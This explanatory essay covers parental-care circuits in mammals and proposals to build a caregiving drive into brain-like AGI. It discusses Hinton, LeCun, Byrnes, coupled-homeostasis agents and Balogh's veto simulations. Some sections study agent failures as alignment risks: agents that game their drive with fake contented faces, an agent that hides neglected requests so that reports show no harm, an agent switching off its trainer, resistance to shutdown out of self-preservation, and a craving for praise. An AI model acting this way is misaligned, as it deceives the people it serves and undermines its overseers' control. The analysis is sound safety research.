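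Reciprocity is a stronger alternative explanation. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that animals can benefit from helping non-relatives who will later return the favor. If so, they should prefer partners who can repay them. But in *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, mice groomed stressed adults whether or not they were familiar, which fits a response to distress better than an exchange between regular partners.

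A looser kind of reciprocity could still matter. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* reports that receiving comfort affects how a mouse later grooms others. Comfort activated the posterior intralaminar thalamus, which also relays touch and pup calls in parents, but did not significantly increase activity in the MPOA. A mouse's willingness to help therefore depends on both its parental circuit and how others have treated it.

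Culture affects how much people help. Sonne and Gash cite a 1975 study of six cultures in which 100% of children in a Kenyan community were classed as altruistic, compared with 8% in an American one. These figures are probably the shares of children who scored above the median for the whole sample, since it is unlikely that 92% of the American children never helped anyone. Children who helped more tended to have chores at home and mothers who contributed economically.

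Sonne and Gash also cite a calculation that, at the population level, culture influences altruism over ten times as much as genes do. This could be true even if everyone's ability to care came from parental circuits. An inherited response to distress could make people able to learn to help strangers, and culture could explain why some societies help them more than others.

The mouse experiments strengthen the offspring-care theory by showing that comforting depends on some of the neurons used in parenting. They can't show which behavior evolved first, because the shared neurons might have supported social contact in general before either behavior existed. Comparing species would help, particularly if researchers found the same neurons in mammals that care for their young but never comfort adults.

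### Care for ill and disabled adults

No study appears to have traced the neural circuit for sustained care of a disabled or chronically ill adult, in humans or any other animal. The closest experiments, on injured, stressed and anesthetized mice, last minutes, and the helper mostly grooms or licks. Caring for a parent with dementia can last years and involve little visible distress or reward.

People have long cared for others who are not their offspring. Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq, lived for years with a badly damaged arm, probable deafness and other injuries. He very likely needed help, but no one can tell from his bones why others gave it.

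Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. When the donors responded to other people's distress, activity in their amygdala and periaqueductal gray was more closely linked than in other people. The researchers suggested that the parental care system was involved. The scans are indirect evidence and don't establish this, because the periaqueductal gray also contributes to pain and fear. Donating a kidney is also a single decision, and its motives may differ from those behind daily nursing.

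Preston's model explains emergency help better than long-term care. A chronically ill adult may not look or sound like an infant, and their need rarely ends when somebody helps. Long-term carers are probably also motivated by attachment to a particular person, a sense of duty, and the expectations of people around them. It is unclear how much parental circuits contribute once these motives are present.

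### Neglect and cruelty

The capacity to care for unrelated young is widespread among mammals, but an adult often needs hormones, experience or the right social setting before it provides that care. Virgin male mice kill pups, ewes that have bonded with their own lambs drive other hungry lambs away, and most virgin rats ignore pups for days. Anyone who claims that parental circuits make mammals generally caring has to explain why such failures are common.

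Human care for other people's children is also uneven. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported in the 1980s that stepparents killed young children at a much higher rate than genetic parents did, although later researchers disputed the size of the difference and found none in Sweden. Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) found a higher risk of maltreatment in Dutch stepfamilies but not in adoptive families. Stepparents and adoptive parents can both be genetically unrelated to the child, so a lack of relatedness can't be the whole explanation. Adoptive parents choose to raise a child and usually go through screening, while a stepparent may have joined the family mainly to be with the child's mother or father.

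Some people respond very little to others' suffering. Sonne and Gash describe a spectrum from psychopaths, in whom they report muted emotional processing, to extreme altruists, in whom they report enhanced emotional processing. They cite an estimate that 16% of male prisoners in the United States are psychopaths. People without a disorder can also be cruel. They can be devoted parents and still harm members of another group, and many who love a dog eat pigs without much concern for how the pigs lived.

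Adoption, fostering and pet care are strong evidence that human care can extend well beyond genetic offspring. They are weaker evidence that it does so by default, because adopters and pet owners usually choose whom to care for and then spend months in close contact with them. A person may also respond warmly to photographs of children without doing anything to help most of them.

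## How a caregiving drive could be pointed at humans in a brain-like AGI

People care for adopted children, pets and sometimes strangers, so a caregiving drive can extend beyond the caregiver's own offspring. Some AI researchers want to build a similar drive into a machine and direct it at humans. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made the best-known proposal, and Steven Byrnes has given a much more detailed account of how such a drive might work.

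### Hinton's "maternal instincts" and LeCun's guardrails

Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his reasoning. Hinton expects any intelligent AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doesn't think people should try to dominate it. He said a baby's influence over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a smarter one. He expected most AI mothers to keep the instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. But he said he didn't know how to build it, according to Entrepreneur.

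In Toronto in spring 2026, Hinton said that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and that only such AIs could protect people from rogue ones. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling this "the best I can do here, so far". At the Starmus festival in Tenerife that October, he argued that this care should last even if AIs become able to change their own programming, as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports.

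Three days later he gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture, which TU Wien Informatics' *#LiveStream* (2026) announced as "Is AI Like us and will it like us?" There he came closer to describing a method. According to Krone's *KI-Pionier*, he wants developers to put as much effort into making AI kind as into making it intelligent, and to train it on good behavior before it sees any bad behavior. Developers now train models on everything and then use human feedback to suppress bad tendencies, which he compared to painting over a rusty car. News' *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that he also thinks superintelligent "mothers" might control AIs that lack this care, although people could not.

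Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Hinton's 2025 speech on LinkedIn. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him describing Hinton's idea as "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that the guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy and simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun compares these guardrails to animal instincts, and notes that parental instincts also lead people and other animals to protect helpless creatures of other species.

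The two proposals differ more than LeCun's response suggests. Hinton thinks keeping AI permanently subservient won't work, while LeCun makes subservience one of his guardrails.

The comparison with a mother also has limits. A baby's cries influence her only because she already has drives that respond to them. Those drives can fail, as when females of some species neglect or kill their young because food is scarce. Neither Hinton nor LeCun has explained how a machine would identify the people it should care for, and a rule against running people over works only if something inside the machine reliably corresponds to "people".

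### Does care need chemistry?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the chemistry of care. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, cites his objection and adds her own, that AI needs governance and accountability rather than a dated view of motherhood. Thagard is right about the chemistry, since a mammal's care depends on oxytocin, prolactin, dopamine and steroid hormones, and a computer has none of these.

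One reply is that molecules such as oxytocin matter because of how they change the brain's processing, and software could make the same changes by other means. In mice, oxytocin briefly weakens inhibition in the auditory cortex, which helps the cortex learn to respond to pup calls. A program could get a similar result by raising its learning rate while processing a particular sound.

Some biological evidence supports this reply, since even in animals the same behavior doesn't always require the same molecule. Mice without oxytocin signaling can still be competent parents, and mothers and fathers seem to reach similar behavior through partly different hormonal mechanisms.

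But nobody has a complete list of what each hormone does. Prolactin affects milk production, exercise and aggression as well as care, so an engineer who copied only its known effects on care might leave out something important. The reply also concerns what a machine would want and do, not what it would feel, so someone who thinks care requires feeling can reasonably reject it. People would still be safer with a machine that reliably protected them.

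### Why intelligence alone wouldn't produce care

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 post, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. He assigns the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum to the Learning Subsystem, which starts out random and learns from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the Steering Subsystem, where genes specify the circuits. These circuits supply innate drives, for example by making food rewarding to a hungry person and pain unpleasant. They are roughly equivalent to an AI's reward function, which scores what happens to a learning agent and so shapes what it comes to want.

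If this is right, an engineer could copy the learning part without copying human drives. The resulting machine might learn a great deal about people, including what hurts them, and still have no objection to hurting them. A con artist can likewise understand his victims' feelings without caring about them. The machine would have a human-like drive to care only if somebody built it in.

Byrnes argues that ordinary learning would undo any empathy that developed by itself in a brain-like AGI. Such empathy might develop if the machine used the same concept for its own distress and a person's, so that thinking about the person's distress felt bad.

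Suppose a circuit predicts the machine's own distress. It outputs 1 whenever the machine thinks about distress, because that thought has usually accompanied actual distress. Seeing an upset person makes the machine think about distress, but the machine itself is fine, so the correct output is 0. If each correction halves the error, the output falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 over three encounters. With more practice, the circuit could learn to tell the two situations apart and respond only to the machine's own distress. If people's empathy works this way, something must prevent them from unlearning it.

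Hinton's plan to start with examples of good behavior may suit language models, which begin by learning to imitate human text. But a brain-like AGI would learn mainly from its own experience and rewards, so the examples might teach it what kindness looks like without making it want to be kind.

### The symbol grounding problem

It is hard to design a machine that is rewarded when people are doing well, because the machine builds its own concepts as it learns and none of them comes with a label. Byrnes writes that a learned concept might amount to "pattern 387294". The designer can't write a rule about that pattern in advance, because it doesn't exist yet and might have a different number in another machine. This difficulty, called the symbol grounding problem, also applies to genes, which can't encode a rule about a specific pattern the brain hasn't learned yet.

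Byrnes gives the example of gossip. Hearing that Xiu finds you cute may affect you very differently from hearing that Fang does, although the two sentences sound nearly the same. An innate rule can't explain the difference if it responds to speech in general. It somehow has to use what the brain has learned about Xiu and Fang.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the third version of a preprint on the same theory, poses the problem in much the same way. Its proposed solution, which Byrnes still presents as a sketch, draws on innate visual detectors, learning in the amygdala, involuntary attention and changes in learning rate.

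### From crude detectors to another person's feelings

The sketch begins with detectors in the brainstem and hypothalamus that work without learning. A spider detector, for instance, might respond to anything small that skitters, so it would miss a motionless spider and go off for a centipede. Byrnes proposes that people have similar detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking, much as mice have for the smell and shape of a pup. Any of these detectors can turn on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).

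These detectors respond only to what is present, but people also react when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them. Byrnes attributes this to short-term predictors, learning circuits found mainly in the amygdala and nearby regions. A predictor receives unlabeled patterns from the cortex and learns, from timing alone, which of them tend to be active when an innate detector fires. Afterward, those patterns, such as the one for "spider", can set off the same reaction by themselves.

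Coincidences in timing can also create false connections. If you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs past, a predictor might associate her with alarm. Byrnes thinks the detector prevents this by forcing your attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream. The predictor also learns only while you are paying attention to what you see.

He uses the same kind of control to explain how the brain reads other people's feelings. Some predictors learn from your own body, so your concept of stress comes to predict bodily stress. When your boss Zoe walks in, the flag turns on and your attention leaves your own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. During that time, your concepts for feelings settle on whatever best fits your other thoughts, which are now about Zoe. If she looks stressed, your concept of stress becomes active and the predictor responds.

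Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat this response as information about Zoe. Empathy would need the response to persist despite the mismatch with your own body, and it does, because the predictor isn't learning at that moment.

Byrnes calls the process a transient empathetic simulation, but he grants that it may be only a learned association between how Zoe looks and the concept of stress. He also thinks innate drives can respond directly only to feelings. The hypothalamus and brainstem have signals for arousal and body temperature but none for saxophones, so no innate drive can respond directly to whether Zoe is looking at one.

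### From a cry to a child's welfare

Byrnes's examples mostly involve adults, but we can also apply the model to a parent. Suppose a baby called Mia cries in the next room. A detector in her father's brainstem responds to the pitch and rhythm of the cry, turns on the flag and draws his attention to the sound. He goes in and sees her red face and empty bottle. His predictors connect these patterns with the flag, and eventually the thought of Mia turns it on even when she is silent or miles away.

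As he looks at Mia, he briefly stops attending to his own body. His concept of discomfort becomes active because it fits what he sees, and this triggers a predictor that learned from his own discomfort. With the flag on, the predictor's response represents Mia's discomfort.

Whether this bothers him depends on what Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit. It includes a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and physiological arousal adjusts the response according to how much is at stake. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simple formula gives the idea:

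reward = stakes × friendliness × the other person's apparent feeling

In this illustration, stakes range from 0 to 1, while friendliness and apparent feeling range from −1 to 1. With stakes of 0.8, friendliness of 1 and an apparent feeling of −0.5, Mia's discomfort gives her father a reward of −0.4. Once he has fed her and her apparent feeling has risen to 0.5, the reward is 0.4. If he saw her as an enemy, with friendliness of −1, her discomfort would be rewarding, which is the spite in the circuit's name.

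The father learns to value whatever leads to Mia feeling good. Because he can think ahead, he also values things she will never notice, such as a lock on the medicine cabinet. Blocking out her crying with headphones wouldn't solve his problem, because he would still believe she was hungry. If mother rats have a drive like this, a mother given one lever that warms a cold pup and another that only muffles its calls should choose the first.

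### Replacing the child with an adult

Suppose the person in distress is Daniel, an adult who has just lost his job. He doesn't have an infant's cry or face, but other detectors respond to his voice and face and turn on the flag. The rest can work as it did for Mia. But if Daniel is a stranger, with stakes of 0.2 and friendliness of 0.1, the same degree of unhappiness gives a reward of only −0.01. The circuit for caring about adults could be complete and still have almost no effect on behavior.

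Byrnes says little about what determines friendliness. He suggests that people come to count as friends partly because good things happen around them, for example if they bring you food when you are hungry. An AGI with this rule might care most about the people who were useful to it.

An AGI's own kind would be other machines, so its designer would have to supply detectors for humans. Identifying faces and voices is probably the easy part, because existing software already does it well. It is harder to see how an AGI without a body could learn from its own signals what hunger or bereavement feels like. It might connect such states to a general signal for displeasure, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

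Adults also want things besides feeling good. Daniel may prefer the truth about his prospects to a comforting lie. An AGI whose caregiving drive responds only to his apparent feelings would favor the lie unless another motive opposed it.

The circuit can also produce a desire for approval. Eye contact strongly activates it, as does someone saying "hey" to get your attention. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so the pleasure or displeasure you detect is often about you. You may therefore learn to want people to be pleased with you more than you want them to be well. Byrnes thinks this explains why some people crave admiration but have relatively little compassion.

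An AGI assistant would be especially likely to develop this problem, because most of the people it met would be talking to it. Its designer could copy the human circuit faithfully and still end up with a machine that wants praise. This prediction depends on a speculative model, and nobody has tested it.

### Sympathy reward and looking away

In a November 2025 follow-up post, Byrnes calls the compassionate side of the circuit "sympathy reward". It makes thinking about a friend's happiness pleasant and thinking about a friend's suffering unpleasant. Because the reward depends on what people are thinking, and they have some control over that, they can learn from it to avoid thinking about those who suffer.

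Suppose Mia's father is so tired that getting up is worth −0.5 to him. Feeding her is then worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and lying awake thinking about her hunger is worth −0.4. If he can put her out of his mind, he gets 0, which is the best of the three outcomes. People do something similar when they change the channel to avoid pictures of a famine.

They can also get rid of the discomfort by deciding that the victims don't feel much or deserve to suffer. In the formula, these beliefs reduce the apparent feeling or the friendliness. Byrnes's follow-up connects sympathy reward with dehumanization as well as compassion.

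A loud cry limits this kind of avoidance because it is hard to think about anything else while hearing one. But that mostly protects people who are nearby and able to make a noise. An AGI might be much better than a person at directing its own attention, and could perhaps arrange never to receive bad news. Sympathy reward would then do little for people whose suffering the AGI could avoid noticing.

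### What animal research supports

Byrnes is more confident in some parts of his model than in others. He describes the two subsystems, the innate detectors, and the short-term predictors as "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and the empathetic simulations. The compassion/spite circuit is newer, and he calls his examples of specific social instincts "oversimplified at best". Some of the animal evidence is less favorable to the model than these ratings suggest.

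| Part of the model | Closest animal evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors | Virgin male mice attack silicone dummies with a pup's shape and smell | Well supported |
| One flag for all signs of a conspecific | Pup odor and pup calls reach partly separate neurons | Conjecture |
| Predictors that extend innate reactions to learned cues | Mother rats that have learned to fear an odor freeze when they smell it alone | Supported in outline |
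| Innate signals that control when learning happens | Oxytocin helps the auditory cortex of mice learn pup calls | Plausible, though the mechanism differs |
| Reading another's feelings through one's own | No direct evidence from parental circuits | Conjecture |
| Friend or enemy setting that reverses sympathy | Care and attack neurons in mice inhibit each other | Conjecture |

Byrnes's best guess is that the flag is somewhere in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, the same part of the brain as the MPOA. Calcitonin-receptor neurons are better candidates there than galanin neurons, which respond little to adults. But the flag should also turn on when an animal thinks about an absent companion, which would be hard to test in a mouse. Byrnes suggests finding an innate face detector, tracing where it sends its signals and studying those targets one by one.

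The evidence for empathetic simulation is weaker still. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly toward them. He acknowledges that a rat could simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. Similarly, a mouse might retrieve a pup because its calls are unpleasant to hear. The results of the parental experiments can all be explained without assuming that the adult represents what the pup feels.

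Byrnes expects the friend or enemy setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. The MPOA and BNST neurons with estrogen receptor alpha inhibit each other in this way and determine whether a mouse cares for a pup or attacks it, but nobody has shown that they change whether the pup's distress is rewarding. Byrnes also found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to spite a rat they hate, so rodents may have a compassion circuit without spite.

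Supporters of the two-subsystem model also cite the diversity of cell types as evidence. In a 2023 preprint, Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and colleagues sorted cells from across the mouse brain by gene expression and found very high diversity in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. This would be expected if genes build many specific circuits there, because wiring those circuits requires some way to distinguish the cells being connected. A general learning algorithm, by contrast, can be built by repeating a smaller set of cell types many times.

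The diversity is good evidence that these regions contain a lot of specialized machinery. It is weaker evidence that the machinery supplies rewards, since many hypothalamic cells regulate the body directly, for example by controlling temperature or releasing hormones. Gene expression also doesn't show what a cell computes.

### Does the plasticity of parental circuits contradict the model?

Jamieson and Kohl's 2026 review emphasizes how much parental circuits change with hormones, age and experience. These changes are compatible with a model in which genes specify the Steering Subsystem, because a circuit can change without learning its function from scratch, much as a thermostat can have an adjustable setting.

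The changes in galanin neurons during pregnancy and the overnight onset of care in juvenile mice both fit this description, since neither depends on earlier experience with pups. The brain changes a great deal in both cases, but the result seems largely built in.

Sensitization is harder to explain this way because contact with pups changes how an adult treats them for weeks or months. Some of the known changes involve the amygdala, which Byrnes already counts as part of the Learning Subsystem. Activity in the MPOA also increases, but stronger input from regions that have learned could explain this. If the MPOA itself stores the experience, the boundary between the two subsystems is less sharp than Byrnes's summary implies.

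Plasticity would contradict the model more directly if hypothalamic neurons could learn to respond to arbitrary new cues. An experimenter could test this by repeatedly pairing pups with an artificial odor, such as almond, and checking whether the odor alone activates the MPOA neurons. If it did, the experimenter could then silence the amygdala and cortex. If the neurons still responded to the odor, that would suggest the learning had happened in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

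The amygdala raises the opposite problem. Its medial part, where stimulation can make mice groom pups or kill them, looks more like an innate circuit than a general learning system. Byrnes's division may be right about the kinds of processing the brain does, even if it doesn't match anatomical regions exactly.

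## Which features to copy, change or leave out

A designer who could point a caregiving drive at humans would still have to decide which parts of mammalian care to build. Natural selection kept those parts because they helped parents leave descendants, and a designer has a different goal. Abandoning a litter during a famine can leave a mother mouse with more descendants, but an AGI that abandoned people whenever its resources ran short would be dangerous.

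The table sorts eight features of mammalian care. The sorting is a matter of judgment, and several of the choices have costs.

| Choice | Feature | Function in mammals | Counterpart in an agent | How a copy could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Several redundant cues | A parent can still recognize a pup after losing one sense | Separate detectors for faces, voices and movement | One faulty input fools several detectors at once |
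| Copy | Reward tied to the recipient's state | Would make a parent relieve cold or hunger, though experiments haven't separated this from wanting contact | Reward that rises and falls with a person's estimated wellbeing | The agent changes the estimate and not the wellbeing |
| Copy | Care that persists once learned | Experienced animals keep caring for weeks or months | Learned judgments that later training can't overwrite | Mistakes persist too |
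| Change | Who counts as a recipient | Directs milk and protection mostly to the parent's own young | Care for all people, with no need to bond first | The agent overlooks some people or ranks them lower |
| Change | The end of care at weaning | Frees the mother to raise another litter | Help that recedes when a person wants it to, while protection continues | Help stops too early or never recedes |
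| Leave out | Suppression by hunger or stress | Saves the parent for later litters | Care that weakens when power or computing time is scarce | Care fails in emergencies |
| Leave out | Attack circuits | Remove unrelated young | A setting that makes some people's suffering rewarding | An error in the setting turns a carer into an attacker |
| Leave out | Aggression toward outsiders | Protects the litter | Force against anyone who seems to threaten the people in its care | The agent mistakes its overseers for a threat |

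### Agents with needs coupled to another's

Researchers have already built small agents whose reward depends on another agent's state. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man began this work with a workshop paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) extended it to three simulated worlds. Each agent has an energy level to keep near a set point. Its drive measures how far the level is from that point, and the agent earns reward by reducing the drive.

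In the simplest world, one agent has food, and its partner has none and no way to get any. Energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step unless the agent eats, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes the food to its partner.

Yoshida and Man compared an agent that could see its partner's energy level with one whose own drive included half of its partner's drive. Only the second agent learned to share, and it kept both itself and its partner alive.

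The drive is about 0.05 when an agent's energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Suppose the first agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing the food carries a 10% risk that the first agent's own energy drops, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29, and without coupling it gets nothing in return. Coupling makes passing clearly better, because feeding the partner reduces the combined drive by about 1.47. But if both agents' energy is low, eating reduces the drive by 2.94, so an agent that looks only one step ahead feeds itself first.

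The same pattern appeared when the agent had to fetch food and carry it to a trapped partner, and when both agents moved around freely. In another test, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an "expression" of five numbers. It learned to read these by comparing its own expressions with its own energy level. In the fetching task, pairs survived about 2,800 steps on average when the agent had both coupling and this training, and about 1,200 with coupling alone, though those results varied widely. With the training alone, they survived about 340 steps.

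This resembles Byrnes's idea that people read others' feelings through their own. However, both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A machine and a person would do this differently, so a machine that learned only from its own signals could badly misread people.

In a master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) found that small networks playing a cooperative game can develop shared representations of themselves and their partner. But Wyrick trained them on labeled examples, so the result doesn't test Byrnes's argument that learning from reward would undo this kind of empathy.

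Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the main finding with an agent that plans ahead and considers only its own predicted internal state. In a one-step task, the agent switched from eating to passing when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. In a longer task, removing the coupling or scrambling the information about the partner stopped the helping. When the agents used energy faster, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue.

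These programs are tiny, and in all of them the designer made the partner's need part of the agent's own drive. They are good evidence that an agent concerned only with its own state won't help just because it can see a need. They don't solve the harder problem of connecting the drive to a real person.

### Does care need vulnerability?

A designer would want to leave out the competition between an agent's own needs and another's, which resembles the way hunger competes with care in mice. Sanyal's result suggests that coupling can bring this competition back, because the agent then cares through its own needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, cites a study in which an energy deficit made helping less likely.

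One solution is to give the agent no needs of its own. It would still have to keep its battery charged, but it could treat charging as a means of helping people.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that agents should be vulnerable. An agent that can be damaged or fail permanently has a reason to keep its future options open. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so in the long run it benefits from keeping those agents healthy and able to act. The agent may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, because it has no sharp boundary between itself and the things it depends on.

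In the first part of this argument, care is a means to the carer's own survival. A newborn pup does nothing to help its mother survive, so parental care must work differently. An AGI that cared about people only because it depended on them would also lose its reason to care once it stopped depending on them.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's experiments in support, but those agents were all vulnerable and the uncoupled ones still didn't help. This was true even in a world where an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other fed it. That world is only a weak test of an argument about long periods, though, because an accident struck each agent about once in 2,000 steps, while a reward 100 steps away counted for about a third of its full value.

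Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. This reply is untested, since their paper is a theoretical proposal. The danger of self-preservation is easier to foresee than the benefit, which is a reason to first try coupling without a fear of death. A mother mouse's care overrides her fear when she retrieves a pup from a frightening maze, and that is the useful feature.

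### Protection without attack circuits

Attack circuits look easier to omit, since virgin female mice can care for pups without attacking intruders. But silencing urocortin-3 neurons in male mice didn't make them parental, so a designer would still have to build care separately.

In Byrnes's model, the equivalent of an attack circuit is the friend or enemy setting, which ranged from −1 to 1 in the previous section's illustrative formula. A designer could restrict it to values between 0.5 and 1. An error in this setting could then make the agent care less about somebody, but couldn't make it enjoy their pain.

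This choice has a drawback if people want caring AIs to protect them from rogue ones, as Hinton hopes, because a machine that could never oppose anyone would be a poor guardian. But mother mice also protect pups by carrying them away from danger, and an AGI could warn people, move them to safety or block an attack without any drive to hurt the attacker. It is unclear whether that would be enough against a hostile AI.

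### A veto that reward can't outbid

An AGI that keeps learning might stop caring as its other goals become more rewarding. Balogh looks for a way to prevent this in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (preprint, November 2026). He argues that a machine must be raised to care before it can act like a mother. In his simulations, a "mother" network trains a "child" network and then leaves.

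The main simulation is a small world in which people sometimes become thirsty. The agent has two steps to bring a thirsty person water, which may be clean or poisoned. It can also replace the water or work on a task for reward. A harmless outcome scores 1, failing to help in time (a lapse) scores 0.2, and poisoning someone scores 0.

The agent learns to score how acceptable each action is, and the score has to account for what the action makes possible later. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the agent spends one step on its own task, it harms nobody at that moment but leaves too little time to replace the water and deliver it. Working on its own task therefore scores 0.2, while replacing the water scores 1.

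The measure sorts every combination of situation and action into one of 27 roles, according to whether someone needs help, how much time is left, the state of the water and how the action relates to the person. It doesn't use people's names, and a measure trained with two people worked unchanged with 128.

The agent then vetoes every action that scores below 0.5. If all of them do, it keeps only those with the highest score. It chooses among the remaining actions according to its own reward.

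A simpler design would make harmful actions less valuable without forbidding them. Suppose causing harm multiplies an action's value by 0.2, and the safe action is worth 3. A harmful action worth 10 counts as 2, so the agent chooses the safe one. But if the harmful action is worth more than 15, it counts as more than 3, and the agent chooses it. A smaller multiplier only raises this threshold, for example to 3,000 with a multiplier of 0.001.

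Subtracting a fixed penalty has the same weakness. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent chooses the harmful action once that action's value exceeds 1,003. Balogh shows that a penalty can work if the agent's rewards have a known upper limit and the penalty is large enough. A veto works without such a limit, because the agent never compares the forbidden action's value with anything.

In one test, Balogh raised the reward for the agent's own task from 2 to 60 after the mother left. The agent caused no avoidable harm.

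He also tested whether the judgments survive further training. He added a second world in which the agent must answer people without saying a harmful word, then trained three networks on a task designed to blur the difference between harmful and harmless speech. The program accepted an update only if the network still made every required judgment by a set margin. Otherwise, it tried a smaller update or kept the old network.

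The protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without the harmful word, and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes across both worlds. Without protection, one network's veto allowed harmful speech, and the other two sometimes blocked every action, which would leave people without help.

The 486 episodes came from running three networks in each of 162 starting situations, and each episode lasted at most two actions. The 162 situations were all those in which someone needed help in worlds with two to four people, so the test is a complete check of a very small world.

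Balogh states many of the limits himself. The guarantees require a correct model of what actions lead to, a definition of harm supplied by people, a complete list of roles, and a veto protected from tampering. An agent that receives ordinary language would first have to work out who needs what. He also has no general result showing that the agent would choose to keep its care. In one version, the agent could switch off its mother during training, and doing so gave it more reward whenever the reward for helping was less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task.

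An earlier test, which he had preregistered, failed. One criterion was impossible to meet because it allowed less harm than was unavoidable in that world. But in one of five runs, the agent also caused avoidable harm because its measure covered only immediate consequences.

Protecting the measure from change can also preserve its mistakes, but if it stays open to correction, bad teaching can corrupt it. Suppose a fraction f of its training comes from a source that scores everything 1. A lapse that would otherwise score 0.2 then scores 0.2 + 0.8f, which reaches the threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. A designer therefore has to decide who may change the measure, and can't derive that decision from the mathematics.

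### An agent satisfied by a likeness

Redundant cues make an agent less likely to overlook somebody. If three independent detectors each miss a person 10% of the time, all three miss the person only 0.1% of the time. But if any one detector can trigger care, false alarms become more common. If each of the three responds wrongly to 5% of objects, about 14% of objects will trigger care by mistake.

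Animals make such mistakes. Small birds raise cuckoo chicks, and virgin male mice attack silicone dummies as if they were pups. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes cites people's concern for teddy bears and Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the chatbot LaMDA as examples.

These mistakes usually do people little harm, but an AGI might look for the easiest way to satisfy its drive. Suppose improving one person's life takes 1,000 units of effort, and running a program that displays a contented face takes one. If the drive responds equally to both, the agent gets far more reward from the program for the same effort. Byrnes argues that a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward, so an agent that starts out wanting to help people could gradually learn to want whatever sets off the detectors.

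The best reply is to tie reward to what happens to a person and to treat appearances only as evidence. Balogh tested this by giving trained agents a new action that hid a neglected request. One agent, which had learned from reports of what happened, used the action on almost every step and caused about 22 times the unavoidable harm, while the reports showed no harm. The other agent, which had learned from changes in the person's state, classed hiding a request as a lapse the first time it saw the result, and it caused only the unavoidable harm.

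This strongly supports the reply within the simulation, where the program can read the person's state directly. In the real world, an AGI would have only its sensors and what people tell it. Balogh concedes that his method would fail if the agent could fake the relief itself, and suggests then using the person's thanks as evidence. But an agent able to fake relief might also be able to fake or coerce thanks.

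It would also help for an AGI to know people as individuals. Ewes rejected strange lambs wearing a synthetic copy of their own lamb's odor, so a recognition system tuned to one individual can be hard to fool. An AGI that had followed a particular person's life for years should be harder to satisfy with a generic smiling face. Recognizing individuals protects better against accidental mistakes than against an agent that gains by deceiving itself.

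### Care for some people at others' expense

Concern for one's own group can hurt outsiders even without hostility. Byrnes argues that sympathy can also do harm, because someone too eager to make one person feel better may hurt another or leave the same person worse off later.

An AGI would probably spend most of its time with its users. If its drive responds most strongly to people it can see and hear, it might favor its users over everyone else. For example, it could help a landlord write a persuasive eviction notice without considering the tenant.

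Balogh proposes judging each action by its effect on the person it treats worst. Suppose an action scores 0.9 for Anna and 0.3 for Béla. The average is 0.6, which would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the lowest score is 0.3, so the veto blocks the action however high Anna's score is.

This rule is a good safeguard when few people are involved and a harmless option exists. It works less well on a larger scale, where almost any decision makes somebody worse off. It also ignores how many people are harmed. If one option lets one person die and another lets a thousand die, the lowest score is 0 in both cases, so the rule ranks the two options equally. A designer would need a further principle for such choices, and people disagree about what it should be.

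The rule also protects only people the agent knows about. In one extension of the water world, two people could ask for water at once, but the original 27 roles registered only the first. So with two steps left, the old measure let the agent spend one on its own task, which left too little time to help both people.

Extending care to more recipients is therefore partly a technical task of noticing who is affected. It is also a moral and political task, because someone has to decide how much weight to give future people or animals.

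### Care that keeps adults dependent

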